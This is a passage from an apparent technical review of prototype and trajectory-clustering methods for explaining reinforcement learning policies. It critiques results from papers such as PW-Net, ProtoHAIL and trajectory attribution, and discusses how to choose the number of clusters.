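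Ragodos and colleagues also used ProtoX to diagnose a Mario agent that never jumps and dies at the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision most closely to a prototype from the start of the level, where the path is clear. When they covered parts of that prototype, only the sky seemed to affect the similarity. They conclude that the agent looks only at the sky, but they tested ProtoX's similarity measure, not the agent's network. ProtoX can imitate an agent that never jumps without distinguishing an enemy from empty ground. The agent's own network might respond to the enemy and still fail to produce a jump.

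### A wrapper around the agent

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, modify the agent instead of copying it. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, keeps the agent's encoder and replaces its final layer. A person first chooses example states for each action, such as a left bend for steering left. For a new state, the encoder produces an embedding, and a separate small linear layer for each prototype transforms it. PW-Net then applies the logarithmic similarity from the previous section and adds up the results:

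$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{ij}\,\ln\frac{d_{ij}^2+1}{d_{ij}^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here a′_i is the output for action i, and d_ij is the distance between the transformed embedding and prototype j for that action. A person also sets the weights W′_ij. Training adjusts only the small linear layers to reproduce the original agent's actions.

Suppose the steering output uses a right-bend prototype with a weight of 1 and a left-bend prototype with a weight of −1. If the squared distances to them are 0.5 and 4, the similarities are 1.10 and 0.22, and the car steers right with a value of 1.10 − 0.22 = 0.88.

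The wrapper then drives the car, so the prototypes are part of the calculation. But the wrapper is a new policy, and it explains the old one only as far as the two act alike. The linear layers also determine how close a road is to a prototype, so a road that looks nothing like the chosen bend can still match it.

*Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) presents Shared-PW-Net, which learns its prototypes so that nobody has to choose them. It keeps a common pool of prototype vectors and gives each action a few slots. Training gradually assigns one prototype to each slot, and a penalty discourages an action from using the same prototype twice. Different actions can share a prototype, so a bend can be an example of both steering and braking. For each action, the program clusters the states in which the agent took that action and uses the k-means centres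 as starting vectors. Training then adjusts the vectors, and after the first ten passes the program projects them onto real states every two passes.

| Policy | Car Racing reward | Car Racing squared error | Pong reward | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net with simple trainable prototypes | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.8% |

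The squared error and the agreement measure how closely each policy's actions match the original agent's. PW-Net and Shared-PW-Net earn almost the same reward in Car Racing, although Shared-PW-Net's error is seven times as large. In Pong, both choose a different action from the original agent on more than a tenth of steps, and Shared-PW-Net plays better than the original agent. A wrapper meant to explain an agent can therefore match or beat its reward while making different decisions.

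The k-means starting points mattered most for the smallest pool. With four prototypes in Car Racing, they raised the reward from 211.48 to 219.20 compared with random starting points. With six, the gain was only 0.30, and in Pong they sometimes lowered the reward.

### Choosing the examples before training the wrapper

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, also choose prototypes automatically, but they do so before training the wrapper. In their tests on the BipedalWalker task, PW-Net with trainable prototypes scored 197.85, compared with 312.32 for the original policy. They argue that it did poorly because the prototypes and the wrapper were learned together.

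The first stage runs the trained agent and records its encoded states and actions. Each state gets a class label based on its action, and each class gets a *proxy*, a learned vector that starts at a random position. A small network maps each encoded state to 50 numbers. One loss pulls each state towards its own class's proxy and pushes it away from the others. A slowly moving average of each proxy smooths out sudden changes during training.

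Another loss preserves the local shape of the data. The program takes a state and its close neighbours and fits a flat, three-dimensional patch through them. It adds further neighbours only if the patch still describes all the points well. The similarity s of two states falls quickly with the distance o from the patch and slowly with the distance p along it:

$$s = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+p)^{N_\beta}}$$

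The program computes s in both directions and takes the average. The loss then trains the network to place the two states at a distance of 2(1 − s). With N_α = 4 and N_β = 0.5, values used in the experiments, a state one unit off the patch has a similarity of 0.06 and a target distance of 1.88, compared with 0.71 and 0.59 for a state one unit along the patch. The network can therefore place two states close together even if they are some way apart, as long as a chain of similar states connects them.

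When training ends, the program replaces each averaged proxy with its nearest real sample, so each action class has one prototype, a state the agent actually encountered. In the second stage, PW-Net keeps these prototypes fixed while it learns its linear layers. But those layers define a new distance, so a state that was typical of its class in the first stage may not be typical under the distance the wrapper uses to act.

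Vamshi and Yang, like Kenny and colleagues, ran a user study, but they also measured rewards on six tasks:

| Task | Original policy | Vamshi and Yang | PW-Net | k-means prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.91 | 220.72 | −1.56 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 | 312.10 | 308.27 | −105.68 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,930.50 | 75,112.60 | 74,980.37 | – |
| Pong | 12.07 | 14.96 | 10.72 | −19.47 |
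| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 218.01 | 216.38 | −423.41 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −83.12 | −84.67 | – |

The automatic prototypes preserve the original policy's reward on every task, but their improvement over PW-Net is less certain. On HumanoidStandup, the improvement is 132 points, with a standard error of about 840. The largest relative gain is in Pong, but Vamshi and Yang copied PW-Net's Pong and Car Racing scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning PW-Net. Those are also the only two tasks in which people chose PW-Net's examples. In the other four, PW-Net used class averages or recorded states whose actions were closest to an idealised action, such as one control at full and the rest at zero.

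### Why the k-means prototypes failed

The k-means scores are very poor. A BipedalWalker robot loses 100 points when it falls, so a score of −105.68 suggests that it fell almost at once. In Pong, where −21 is the worst possible score, the policy lost nearly every point.

Vamshi and Yang blame averages, which are sensitive to outliers and can fall between distinct groups. But on HumanoidStandup and Acrobot, their version of PW-Net used class averages as prototypes and matched the original policy, so averages don't always make the wrapper fail. They write that k-means produced no meaningful policy on these two tasks, even though the k-means centre is the class average when there is one cluster per class.

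They don't report how many k-means clusters they used per class, or whether they replaced the centres with real states. Either could explain the difference. Shared-PW-Net also starts from k-means centres, and it matched the original agent in Car Racing after further training and projection. The failure therefore shows that k-means centres can be unusable as fixed prototypes, but not that the clusters are meaningless or that the flat patches are necessary.

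It would help to test two other sets of prototypes, the real state nearest to each k-means centre and a random real state from each class. The random states are worth testing because random prototype vectors worked about as well as learned ones in the digit classifier from the previous section. If random states also scored about 312 on BipedalWalker, a high reward would be weak evidence that the prototypes were well chosen.

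### Actions without a direction

The class labels cause another problem in tasks with continuous actions. BipedalWalker's action is a list of four numbers, one for the torque on each joint, and each can be positive or negative. Vamshi and Yang take the absolute value of each number and label the state with the largest. (They apply a sigmoid function first, but this doesn't change which one is largest.)

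The actions (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), (−0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) therefore get the same label, although the first two turn the first joint in opposite directions and the third turns it more gently. The actions (0.50, 0.49, 0, 0) and (0.49, 0.50, 0, 0) get different labels, although they would move the robot almost identically. Walking requires the hips to swing both ways, but a single prototype for a hip can show only one direction. The labels lose less information in Car Racing, because Vamshi and Yang give left and right separate classes.

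A robot can walk well even if its prototypes give people a poor idea of how it walks, so the reward doesn't show how well the prototypes explain the policy. The labels reportedly didn't reduce the reward, but they only affect which states the first stage picks, and the wrapper still outputs a continuous torque for each joint.

*This State Looks Like That* (2026) describes a method that keeps the direction of actions. Each state prototype has its own normal distribution over continuous actions, and the policy mixes these distributions according to similarity. A prototype for a hip could then show a typical torque, including its sign, and how much the torque varies. But the method builds the prototypes into the policy during training, so it can't explain a policy that is already trained.

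### Paths through a network

A sequence of states can show how a policy's behaviour develops. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) tested this on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. From many starting states the engine is too weak to climb directly, so the car first has to back up the opposite hill to gain speed. The state consists of the car's position and velocity. In this version, the car loses one point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal.

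The researchers ran a trained policy from 100 starting states spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities. At each step, they recorded the 64 outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, so each run became a path through a 64-dimensional space. They then reduced the paths to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, a method designed to preserve both close neighbours and the overall layout. They chose 13 because the first 13 principal components accounted for 99.9% of the variance.

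TRACLUS, a trajectory clustering algorithm, then cut each path wherever its direction changed sharply and grouped the pieces by position, length and angle. It leaves isolated pieces unclustered, so Remman and Lekkas assigned each one to the cluster with the closest pieces. This layer, unlike a separately trained encoder, feeds directly into the policy's final layer, so differences in its output can affect the action.

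Without PaCMAP, the researchers found 17 clusters, at least one of which mixed three kinds of behaviour, including speeding up to the right and braking. With PaCMAP, they found 42 clusters with more uniform behaviour. They then examined states in which the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal. Two runs started in the same cluster, accelerating right towards the goal, but one soon reversed to gain more speed. Another run began with a seemingly unnecessary switch in direction, then went directly to the goal.

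Remman and Lekkas changed the opening actions in each of these two runs. In the one that reversed, they made the car accelerate left for the first step, which raised its total reward from 17 to 22. In the other, they made it accelerate right for the first three steps, which raised the reward from 37 to 41. The cars reached the goal five and four steps sooner, respectively, so the policy's original choices at those steps really were poor.

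The clusters only drew attention to the runs, and people worked out the better actions from their knowledge of the task. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that for a task this simple, that knowledge alone could have revealed the faults. They also tested each correction from only one starting state, so their tests don't show how far from that state the correction still helps.

### Retraining without a cluster

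Another way to explain a policy's decision is to look for the training trajectories that led to it. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta et al., 2023) does this for offline reinforcement learning. The method encodes the training trajectories, cutting long ones into segments, and clusters the embeddings. For each cluster, it then trains a new policy on the data with that cluster removed.

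To explain a decision, the method compares the original policy's action with the action of each retrained policy in the same state. The clusters whose removal changes the action most become candidates. If there are several, the method picks the one whose removal changes the dataset least, measured by the distance between embeddings of the whole dataset before and after the removal. It then shows people a few trajectories from that cluster.

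The method was tested on a small grid maze, Seaquest and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The maze had 60 trajectories in 10 clusters, with names such as "falling into lava" and "achieving goal in top right corner". Some of these names refer to places in the maze, so the clusters may reflect the environment instead of the policy, as Hu and colleagues warn. In one maze square, the method attributed a rightward move to several trajectories, including some that never passed through that square. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning can carry information about a distant reward back to earlier states.

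Deshmukh and colleagues report that the original policy's estimated value, its expected total reward from the start, equals or exceeds that of every retrained policy. Their own numbers contradict this. In HalfCheetah, removing any of three of the ten clusters raised the estimate. The results for Seaquest are as follows:

| Removed cluster | Estimated value | Decisions that differ from the original | Change in the dataset | Share of decisions attributed |
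|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |

Each policy retrained without one cluster differs from the original on at least 90% of decisions. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two policies that chose at random would differ on about 94% of decisions. Retraining alone may cause most of the disagreement with the original policy. Retraining on the full dataset with a different random seed would test this, but Deshmukh and colleagues don't report doing so.

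The rule for choosing among candidates also seems to strongly affect the shares in the last column. These closely follow the change in the dataset, and the clusters whose removal changes it least have the largest shares. Clusters 5 and 7 together account for 57% of decisions, although removing either one raised the estimated value. Removing cluster 3 almost eliminated the value, but it accounts for only 3% of decisions.

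Deshmukh and colleagues found similar shares with a different learning algorithm and take this as a sign that the method is reliable. But the same rule changes the dataset whichever algorithm is used, which could make the shares similar. The percentages of differing decisions are also identical for the two algorithms to four decimal places in all eight clusters, probably because of a copying error.

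In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work. They had the original code for only part of the maze experiment and wrote the rest themselves. They added two more games, Breakout and Q\*Bert.

| Claim | Maze | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing clusters lowers the estimated value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
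| Clusters represent recognisable behaviours | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In the maze, they counted a behaviour as confirmed if more than 90% of a cluster's trajectories showed it, and they found all three behaviours they looked for. In Seaquest, they found only one of three, refilling the oxygen tank. Their retrained Seaquest policies differed from the original on at most 38% of decisions, compared with 90% or more in the first study. Differences in the game version and training may explain part of this gap.

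Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeated a small human study with 20 participants instead of 10. Participants chose one of the two trajectories from the attributed cluster as the best explanation in about 72.5% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing among the four options. The researchers consider the sample too small to support the claim.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies the same idea to the trained policy's own runs. The policies it studies balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy, according to a user's preference. It records 25 runs for each preference, cuts them into 20-step segments and clusters these. It then trains a smaller policy on all the segments, and further policies each trained without one of the clusters.

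For HalfCheetah with equal preferences, the policy trained on all the data scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. Training without cluster 0 raised the speed score to 2,387 and lowered the energy score to 1,813. Training without cluster 2 lowered the speed score to 1,273 and raised the energy score to 2,360. The segments closest to the cluster centres show small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in cluster 2. Removing each behaviour therefore changed the robot's performance in the expected direction, which is better evidence of what the clusters represent than appearance alone.

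However, the smaller policy is only a stand-in for the original. On a swimming robot with a preference for saving energy, the original scored 51.3 for speed and the stand-in scored 69.8. Removing the most influential cluster lowered the stand-in's score to 50.3, so replacing the original policy made nearly as much difference as removing that cluster. Removing a cluster also leaves less training data, which could explain why some removals made a four-legged robot worse at both of its goals. Removing an equal number of random segments would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing a particular cluster.

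### What the examples leave out

A state prototype doesn't show what happens after the action. Under the same policy, with the heater at full power, one house could warm from 16 to 20 degrees in half an hour and another in three hours. The order and duration of the actions depend on the house as well as the policy, so you can't work them out from the prototype alone.

Seaquest has a similar problem. The agent often shoots before an enemy appears on the screen, so some of ProtoX's prototypes show the submarine firing at nothing. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that people need to know the game to understand these shots. A short segment that continued until the enemy arrived would make the reason for the shot much clearer.

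Recovery from mistakes is also hard to see in a single state. A picture of a walking robot leaning forward could come from an ordinary stride or a stumble, and it doesn't show whether the robot regains its balance. A segment can show the whole recovery, but only if the recordings include a stumble. A robot with a good policy may rarely stumble, so its ordinary runs can leave out the situations that worry an engineer most.

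Rajapakse and colleagues vary the runs by making 5% of the actions random. Remman and Lekkas go further by starting runs across the state space, which is easy in Mountain Car because a state has only two numbers. Ten values for each give 100 starting states. For a robot with 17 numbers in its state, the same grid would need 10¹⁷ starting states, so an engineer has to choose a tiny fraction of them. The clusters then contain no evidence about how the policy behaves in states that those runs never reach.

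## How many prototypes should there be?

Most of the methods so far leave the engineer to choose K, the number of prototypes or clusters. The best choice depends on what the prototypes are for. An engineer may want the K that produces the best policy, the K that matches the real groups in the data, or a K small enough for people to study every prototype.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a year of heater recordings comes from two households, one that uses little heating and one that uses a lot. Two clusters would match the households. A policy that sets the heater by comparing each day with stored examples might need twelve examples, because it has to cover both households in every kind of weather. A visitor who wants to understand the heating might be willing to study only five.

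Some researchers put readability first. *Magnitude-Based Features for Multispecies Spatial Data* (2026) aims for 4 to 8 clusters to keep its pictures simple, although a standard measure of cluster quality kept rising with more clusters. *ProDiff* (Bu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prototypes to fill in the missing points between two known locations on a person's route, but sorted the routes into only six classes for the figure that explains the patterns. The number of prototypes made little difference to accuracy. On eight-point routes, the model placed 89.5% of points within 10 kilometres of the right place with either 15 or 20 prototypes, and 90.2% with 25.

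### ProtoHAIL's five settings

Wang and colleagues trained ProtoHAIL with every K from 2 to 6:

| K | Hot nodes | Remaining cores | Airline compensation (millions) | Airline profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 8,067 | 0.32 | 12.59 |
| 3 | 0% | 8,161 | 0.27 | 13.10 |
| 4 | 0% | 8,092 | 0.14 | 13.65 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 8,154 | 0.22 | 13.15 |
| 6 | 0.07% | 8,150 | 0.16 | 12.64 |

Wang and colleagues chose 3 prototypes (K = 3) for the cloud task and 4 for the airlines. In the cloud task, the choice hardly matters. The number of remaining cores varies by only 94, or 1.2%, and K = 5 leaves just 7 fewer than K = 3. There is also no clear trend, since K = 4 leaves fewer cores than 3, 5 or 6. Much of this variation may be due to chance in training, but they don't report the spread across runs for any K. Hot nodes are a slightly better reason to choose 3 or 4, since only those settings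 avoided them, but the share of hot nodes with K = 5 was still only 0.05%.

Airline profit varies more, by 8%, and rises to a single peak at K = 4. Five numbers in random order would rise to one peak and then fall about 12% of the time, so this may be due to chance. The compensation figures don't follow the same pattern.

The winning rows are also ProtoHAIL's final results in the comparison with other methods, so the paper used the same results to choose K and to evaluate the method. This makes the result look better than it is. If all five settings were equally good and differed only by random noise, the best of them would still be 1.16 standard deviations above the true value on average. It would be fairer to choose K on one set of services and report the results on another.

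ProtoHAIL outperforms the other methods at every number of prototypes (K) in the table. Even its worst setting leaves 129 more cores than DAgger, the best of the other methods on that measure, and earns 5.38 million more than behaviour cloning, the best of them on earnings. The table therefore supports the claim that ProtoHAIL works with any K from 2 to 6, but it doesn't show that there are three kinds of cloud service.

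Wang and colleagues could have tested that claim by comparing the clusters with what each service does. The services belong to Microsoft, so someone there knows which ones handle email and which run games. No such test is possible for the airlines, because the expert's overbooking rates were drawn at random from a single range, so there are no separate groups for the four prototypes to match.

### Merging and splitting with an expert

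Wang and colleagues describe another way of arriving at 3 and 4 prototypes. For the cloud task, they used what they already knew about the services to choose six initial prototypes, then let an expert merge or split them during training.

The program chooses which prototypes to ask about with two tests. For each prototype p_k, it turns the distances between p_k and the trajectories in its cluster into a probability distribution and computes the entropy H_k, which measures how spread out that distribution is. It also computes R_k, the average squared distance. It then asks about the prototypes in

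$$\{p_k : H_k \ge U_p\} \;\cap\; \{\text{the } N \text{ prototypes with the largest } R_k\}$$

where U_p is a threshold. Wang and colleagues set N to 5. With six prototypes, the second test excludes only one, and after the first merge it excludes none, so the entropy does nearly all the work. The program also asks about an action if the policy is uncertain about it and the ratio is lower than the expert's, which risks an overload.

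The expert answers with a vote of +1 or −1. The program adds up the votes F(x) on each prototype, pair of prototypes or action x, squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1 with a function G, and uses the result to scale the losses:

$$\Phi(x) = e^{-G(F(x))}$$

$$L' = w_1 L_{rep}\,\Phi(p_k) + w_2 L_{div}\,\Phi(p_i,p_j) + w_3 L_{int}\,\Phi(p_k) + w_4 L_{IM}\,\Phi(a)$$

If the expert keeps voting against a prototype, its losses count up to 2.72 times as much, so training changes it more. Repeated approval can lower that factor to 0.37, so that training changes the prototype very little.

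Merging replaces two prototype vectors with their average. Splitting adds a new vector at the trajectory farthest from the old one. After either change, the network trains for 30 extra rounds to adjust.

Both rules can initially put a new prototype in an odd place. In the first section's example, the heater ran for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours on five days, and the prototype was at their average of 6. A split would start the new prototype at 20 hours, the day with the open window. If instead one prototype stood for the first four days, at 2.5, and another for the last, at 20, a merge would start the merged prototype at 11.25, far from the true average of 6, because the rule ignores how many days each prototype represents. The extra training has to correct this.

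In Wang and colleagues' example, the program reports at step 110 that prototypes 5 and 1 seem unstable, with uncertainties of 0.99 and 1.08, and the expert votes against prototype 1. At step 240 it lists three pairs that seem redundant, and the expert merges prototypes 4 and 1. These questions were sensible because prototype 1's services were getting far more capacity than they used, prototype 5's were getting too little, and prototype 4 had almost no services. The cloud runs needed 6 queries on average and the airline runs needed 8, and no run needed more than 10 to reach stable performance.

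This procedure is more useful to the reader than a table of scores, because someone who knows the services decides whether two prototypes show the same thing. The outcome may depend on the expert and the threshold, though. Performance was stable for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether different runs, thresholds or experts ended with the same number of prototypes. They also don't say whether the K in each row of the table is the number at the start of training or at the end, which could differ if the expert can merge prototypes during training.

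### Where accuracy levels off

Other systems needed more prototypes, partly because each prototype represents something smaller, such as the four-step segments in Jiang and colleagues' sepsis method. That method's accuracy rose quickly as they added prototypes and levelled off after about 25, so they chose 25 to get nearly the best results while keeping the set small. A doctor can't compare 25 prototypes at every dose, so the display shows only the five with the highest weights.

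Matsson and Johansson set the number of stored prototypes, n, separately from the number used for each prediction, q. Raising n from 10 to 50 or 100 had little effect on accuracy, and q = 2 worked well. A doctor has to study n patients to understand the whole model, but only q to understand a single decision.

Ten prototypes are not necessarily enough for every purpose. With n = 10 and q = 2, the model was five points less accurate than an ordinary recurrent network. This matters little for explaining one decision, but more for estimating the value of a different treatment policy. For this, Matsson and Johansson weight each patient's outcome by

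$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where h_t is the patient's history up to step t, π is the new policy and μ̂ is the model's estimate of what doctors do. Any error in μ̂ enters the product at every step. Suppose the model always gives the doctors' actions 5% too little probability. The weight is then too large by a factor of 1.29 after 5 steps, 2.16 after 15 and 4.66 after 30.

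In a sepsis simulator, the weights from the simplest prototype model (n = 10, q = 2) diverged further from an ordinary network's as the trajectories grew from 5 to 30 steps. The effect was smaller in models with more prototypes or more per prediction. At 15 steps, the simplest model's average error in a policy's value was 0.06 larger than the ordinary network's, a small difference next to standard deviations of about 0.25. An engineer who picked K from single-step accuracy alone could still miss an error that builds up over a long hospital stay.

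### Starting with too many clusters

Hu and colleagues cluster trajectories by policy and judge the number of clusters, K, by how well the clusters match the policies that produced the data. For PG-Kmeans, which trains one policy per cluster, they recommend starting with slightly more clusters than there are real groups. With too few, one cluster can merge two policies early and never separate them.

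A merging step then repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters and discards one of their policies, until K* clusters remain. The printed formula scores each cluster only against its own policy, which must be an error, because it would not determine the second cluster in the pair. On the robot data, merging almost eliminated the harm from starting with too many clusters, and on two of the four datasets a larger starting number improved the result. DEC, the method that learns embeddings and clusters together, has no merging step, and its score fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 when K rose to 10.

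Hu and colleagues present this as a way to handle data with an unknown number of groups, but the merging step needs K* as an input. Merging makes the result less sensitive to the starting number, but the method doesn't determine when to stop.

CAAE, their method with a single network for all clusters, has no merging step either. Its average NMI, where 1 is a perfect match to the true policies, changed with K as follows:

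| Dataset | True policies | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 | K = 7 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Takeball | 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Diagonal | 5 | – | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pathfollowing | 3 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

On Hopper and Takeball, extra clusters split real groups and lower the score. On Pathfollowing, where the three policies differ only near the start, the score keeps rising well past three clusters. An analyst who chose K by the best match would pick at least 8, although even that match is poor.

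Choosing K by reward would give yet another answer. Hu and colleagues also ran the policies that PG-Kmeans had trained for its clusters. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the data came from two policies. The best PG-Kmeans policy scored 22 with three clusters, 117 with four, 62 with six and 131 with eight, on a scale where the expert scores 100. These scores vary too erratically to settle K, partly because Hu and colleagues stopped training once the clusters were clear.

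### Elbows and silhouettes

When nobody knows the true groups, analysts use general statistical criteria or none. *Clustering methods for Categorical Time Series and Sequences* (2025) reviews 129 methods and finds that 55 offer no general way to choose the number of clusters. Another 19 determine it automatically, 18 use information criteria and 13 use the silhouette.

The *elbow method* starts from the sum of squared errors, the total squared distance from each point x to the nearest cluster centre c:

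$$SSE_K = \sum_{x}\min_{c}\lVert x-c\rVert^2$$

The SSE of the best clustering never rises as K grows, since an extra centre never has to make the fit worse. The analyst plots SSE against K and looks for a bend, after which more clusters reduce it only slightly.

The *silhouette* measures how much closer a point is to its own cluster than to the next one. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

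$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The analyst chooses the K with the highest average s. A point on its own in a cluster scores 0.

The *variance ratio criterion* compares the error that the clusters remove with the error that remains, and adjusts both for the number of clusters and the number of points n:

$$VRC_K = \frac{(SSE_1 - SSE_K)/(K-1)}{SSE_K/(n-K)}$$

Two small sets of days illustrate these criteria. In the first, the heater's daily running times were 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 hours, which form two obvious groups. In the second, they were 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 hours, which form no groups.

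| K | SSE, two groups | SSE, no groups | Silhouette, two groups | Silhouette, no groups | VRC, two groups | VRC, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | **0.83** | **0.51** | **96** | 13.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 58.5 | **16** |

All three criteria find the two groups in the first set. But in the second set, the SSE also bends at K = 2, where it falls by 77%, and the silhouette is highest at the same K. The variance ratio is highest at K = 3. None of the three criteria can show that one cluster is right, because the silhouette and the variance ratio are undefined for K = 1 and the elbow method needs a drop in SSE before the bend.

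Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that researchers should abandon the elbow altogether. Elbow plots look much the same whether the data contain three clear clusters or none. The two axes have different units, so stretching the plot can move the apparent bend. Several formulas for finding the bend automatically also give a different answer if the analyst merely tries more values of K. Schubert compared many criteria on artificial data. AutoElbow and Kneedle are two of the automatic elbow formulas, and these are the values of K that each criterion chose when the range was wide:

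| Criterion | 3 overlapping clusters | 25 clusters | Even spread | One bell-shaped cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoElbow | 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Kneedle | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance ratio | 3 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| Gap statistic | 3 | 30 | 21 | 1 |
| BIC (corrected version) | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst can often recognise a bad result by looking at the scores and not just at which K has the best one. In the heater example, the best variance ratio is 96 for the days with two groups and only 16 for the days with no groups.

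In Schubert's tests, even a wrong number of clusters can be informative. On the data with 25 clusters, the silhouette gave K = 21, which separated the distinct clusters and merged those that touched. Schubert's own measure showed the largest improvement at K = 8, where the broad structure became visible, and a last improvement at K = 25. Both values could be useful, and Schubert concludes that cluster analysis has no single optimal solution.

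Researchers still use the elbow method when explaining policies. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts simple rules from a trained policy with continuous actions. It clusters the states that the policy visits, chooses K by the elbow method, and creates new states by adding noise to randomly chosen cluster centres. It then fits the rules to the policy's actions in these new states. The clusters only stop the most visited states from dominating the data. A poor K would do limited damage, because nobody reads the clusters as types of behaviour and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues can check the finished rules against the original policy. A display of prototypes has no such check, because people take its K as a finding.

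### Comparing with random data

The *gap statistic* asks whether clustering reduces the error more than it would in data without clusters:

$$Gap(K) = E[\log SSE'_K] - \log SSE_K$$

Here SSE′ is the error from clustering random points spread evenly over the same range, averaged over many sets of points. The analyst takes the smallest K for which Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K+1) − s_{K+1}, where s_{K+1} allows for random variation between the sets. If we use the evenly spread days as a single random set, the days with two groups have gaps of −0.36, 1.39 and 0.88 for K = 1, 2 and 3, and the rule selects K = 2. The rule can also select K = 1, although it failed to on Schubert's evenly spread data.

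*Information criteria* charge a model for each number it has to learn. The Bayesian and Akaike versions are

$$BIC = q\ln N - 2\ln L, \qquad AIC = 2q - 2\ln L$$

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives the data, q is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. These criteria seem a natural fit for clustering by policy, since the objective J in PG-Kmeans is already a log-probability. But each extra cluster adds a whole neural network. With 10,000 weights per policy and a million recorded steps, BIC would accept another cluster only if it raised J by more than 69,000, while AIC would require 10,000. The number of weights also says little about how flexible a trained network really is, so neither threshold deserves much trust.

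The criteria can disagree sharply on the same data. In an example from *The elbow statistic* (2026) with three true clusters, the variance ratio is best at 9 clusters, the silhouette at 2 and the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the widths of clusters with the distances between them, at 6. Only one of the tested versions of the gap statistic finds all three clusters. The paper keeps the idea of an elbow but measures the bend at each number of clusters, K, and compares it with the bends in random data, which gives a p-value for every K. Several values of K can pass this test, so the method can find a few broad groups and also smaller groups inside them.

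### Do the same clusters come back?

An analyst can also disturb the data slightly, cluster again and see whether the same groups return. Afrifa-Yamoah (2026), in *Clustering trajectories of modelled estimates*, applied this idea to the burden of cardiovascular disease in 201 countries from 1990 to 2023. The yearly figures are estimates with published margins of error. Afrifa-Yamoah moved every figure at random within its margin, clustered the countries again, and matched each new cluster to the original cluster with which it shared the most countries. After 1,000 repeats, each country i had a membership probability p_i, the share of repeats in which it returned to its original cluster. The rule for K is

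$$K^* = \max\Big\{K : \min_{c}\; \underset{i\in C_c}{\text{median}}\; p_i \ge 0.80\Big\}$$

so K* is the largest number of clusters for which even the least stable cluster has a median membership probability of at least 0.80.

The gap statistic selected three clusters, but the third had a median membership probability of only 0.70, so the rule selected two. Disease burden fell by a median of 8% in one cluster (78 countries) and 52% in the other (92 countries). Afrifa-Yamoah left the remaining 31 countries unassigned because their membership probabilities were below 0.70. Prototype systems could likewise leave trajectories that keep changing class unassigned to any prototype.

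The right K also depended on the quality of the data. A third well-supported cluster, of former Soviet and Eastern European countries, appeared among the half of countries with the narrowest margins of error. A small K can therefore mean that the data are too noisy to show other groups that exist.

Stable clusters are not always real groups. If each of the evenly spread days changes by up to a quarter of an hour, the best division into two clusters always falls between 5 and 7 hours, so every day stays in its cluster although the data contain no groups. In the Takeball experiment, too, a program could find the same policies in almost every run even though the experts followed different ones. Testing stability can rule out clusters that depend on noise, but the test also needs a comparison with random data.

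### Reporting more than one K

Since no criterion serves all three aims, an engineer should report how the results change with K instead of defending one number. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Train the policy with each K from 1 to about 10, using several random seeds, and measure its performance on services, patients or robots that played no part in training. Report the spread across seeds, and treat every K within that spread of the best as equally good.
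2. Repeat the clustering on random samples of the data. The samples should contain whole services or patients, because hours from the same service resemble each other too closely to count as separate evidence.
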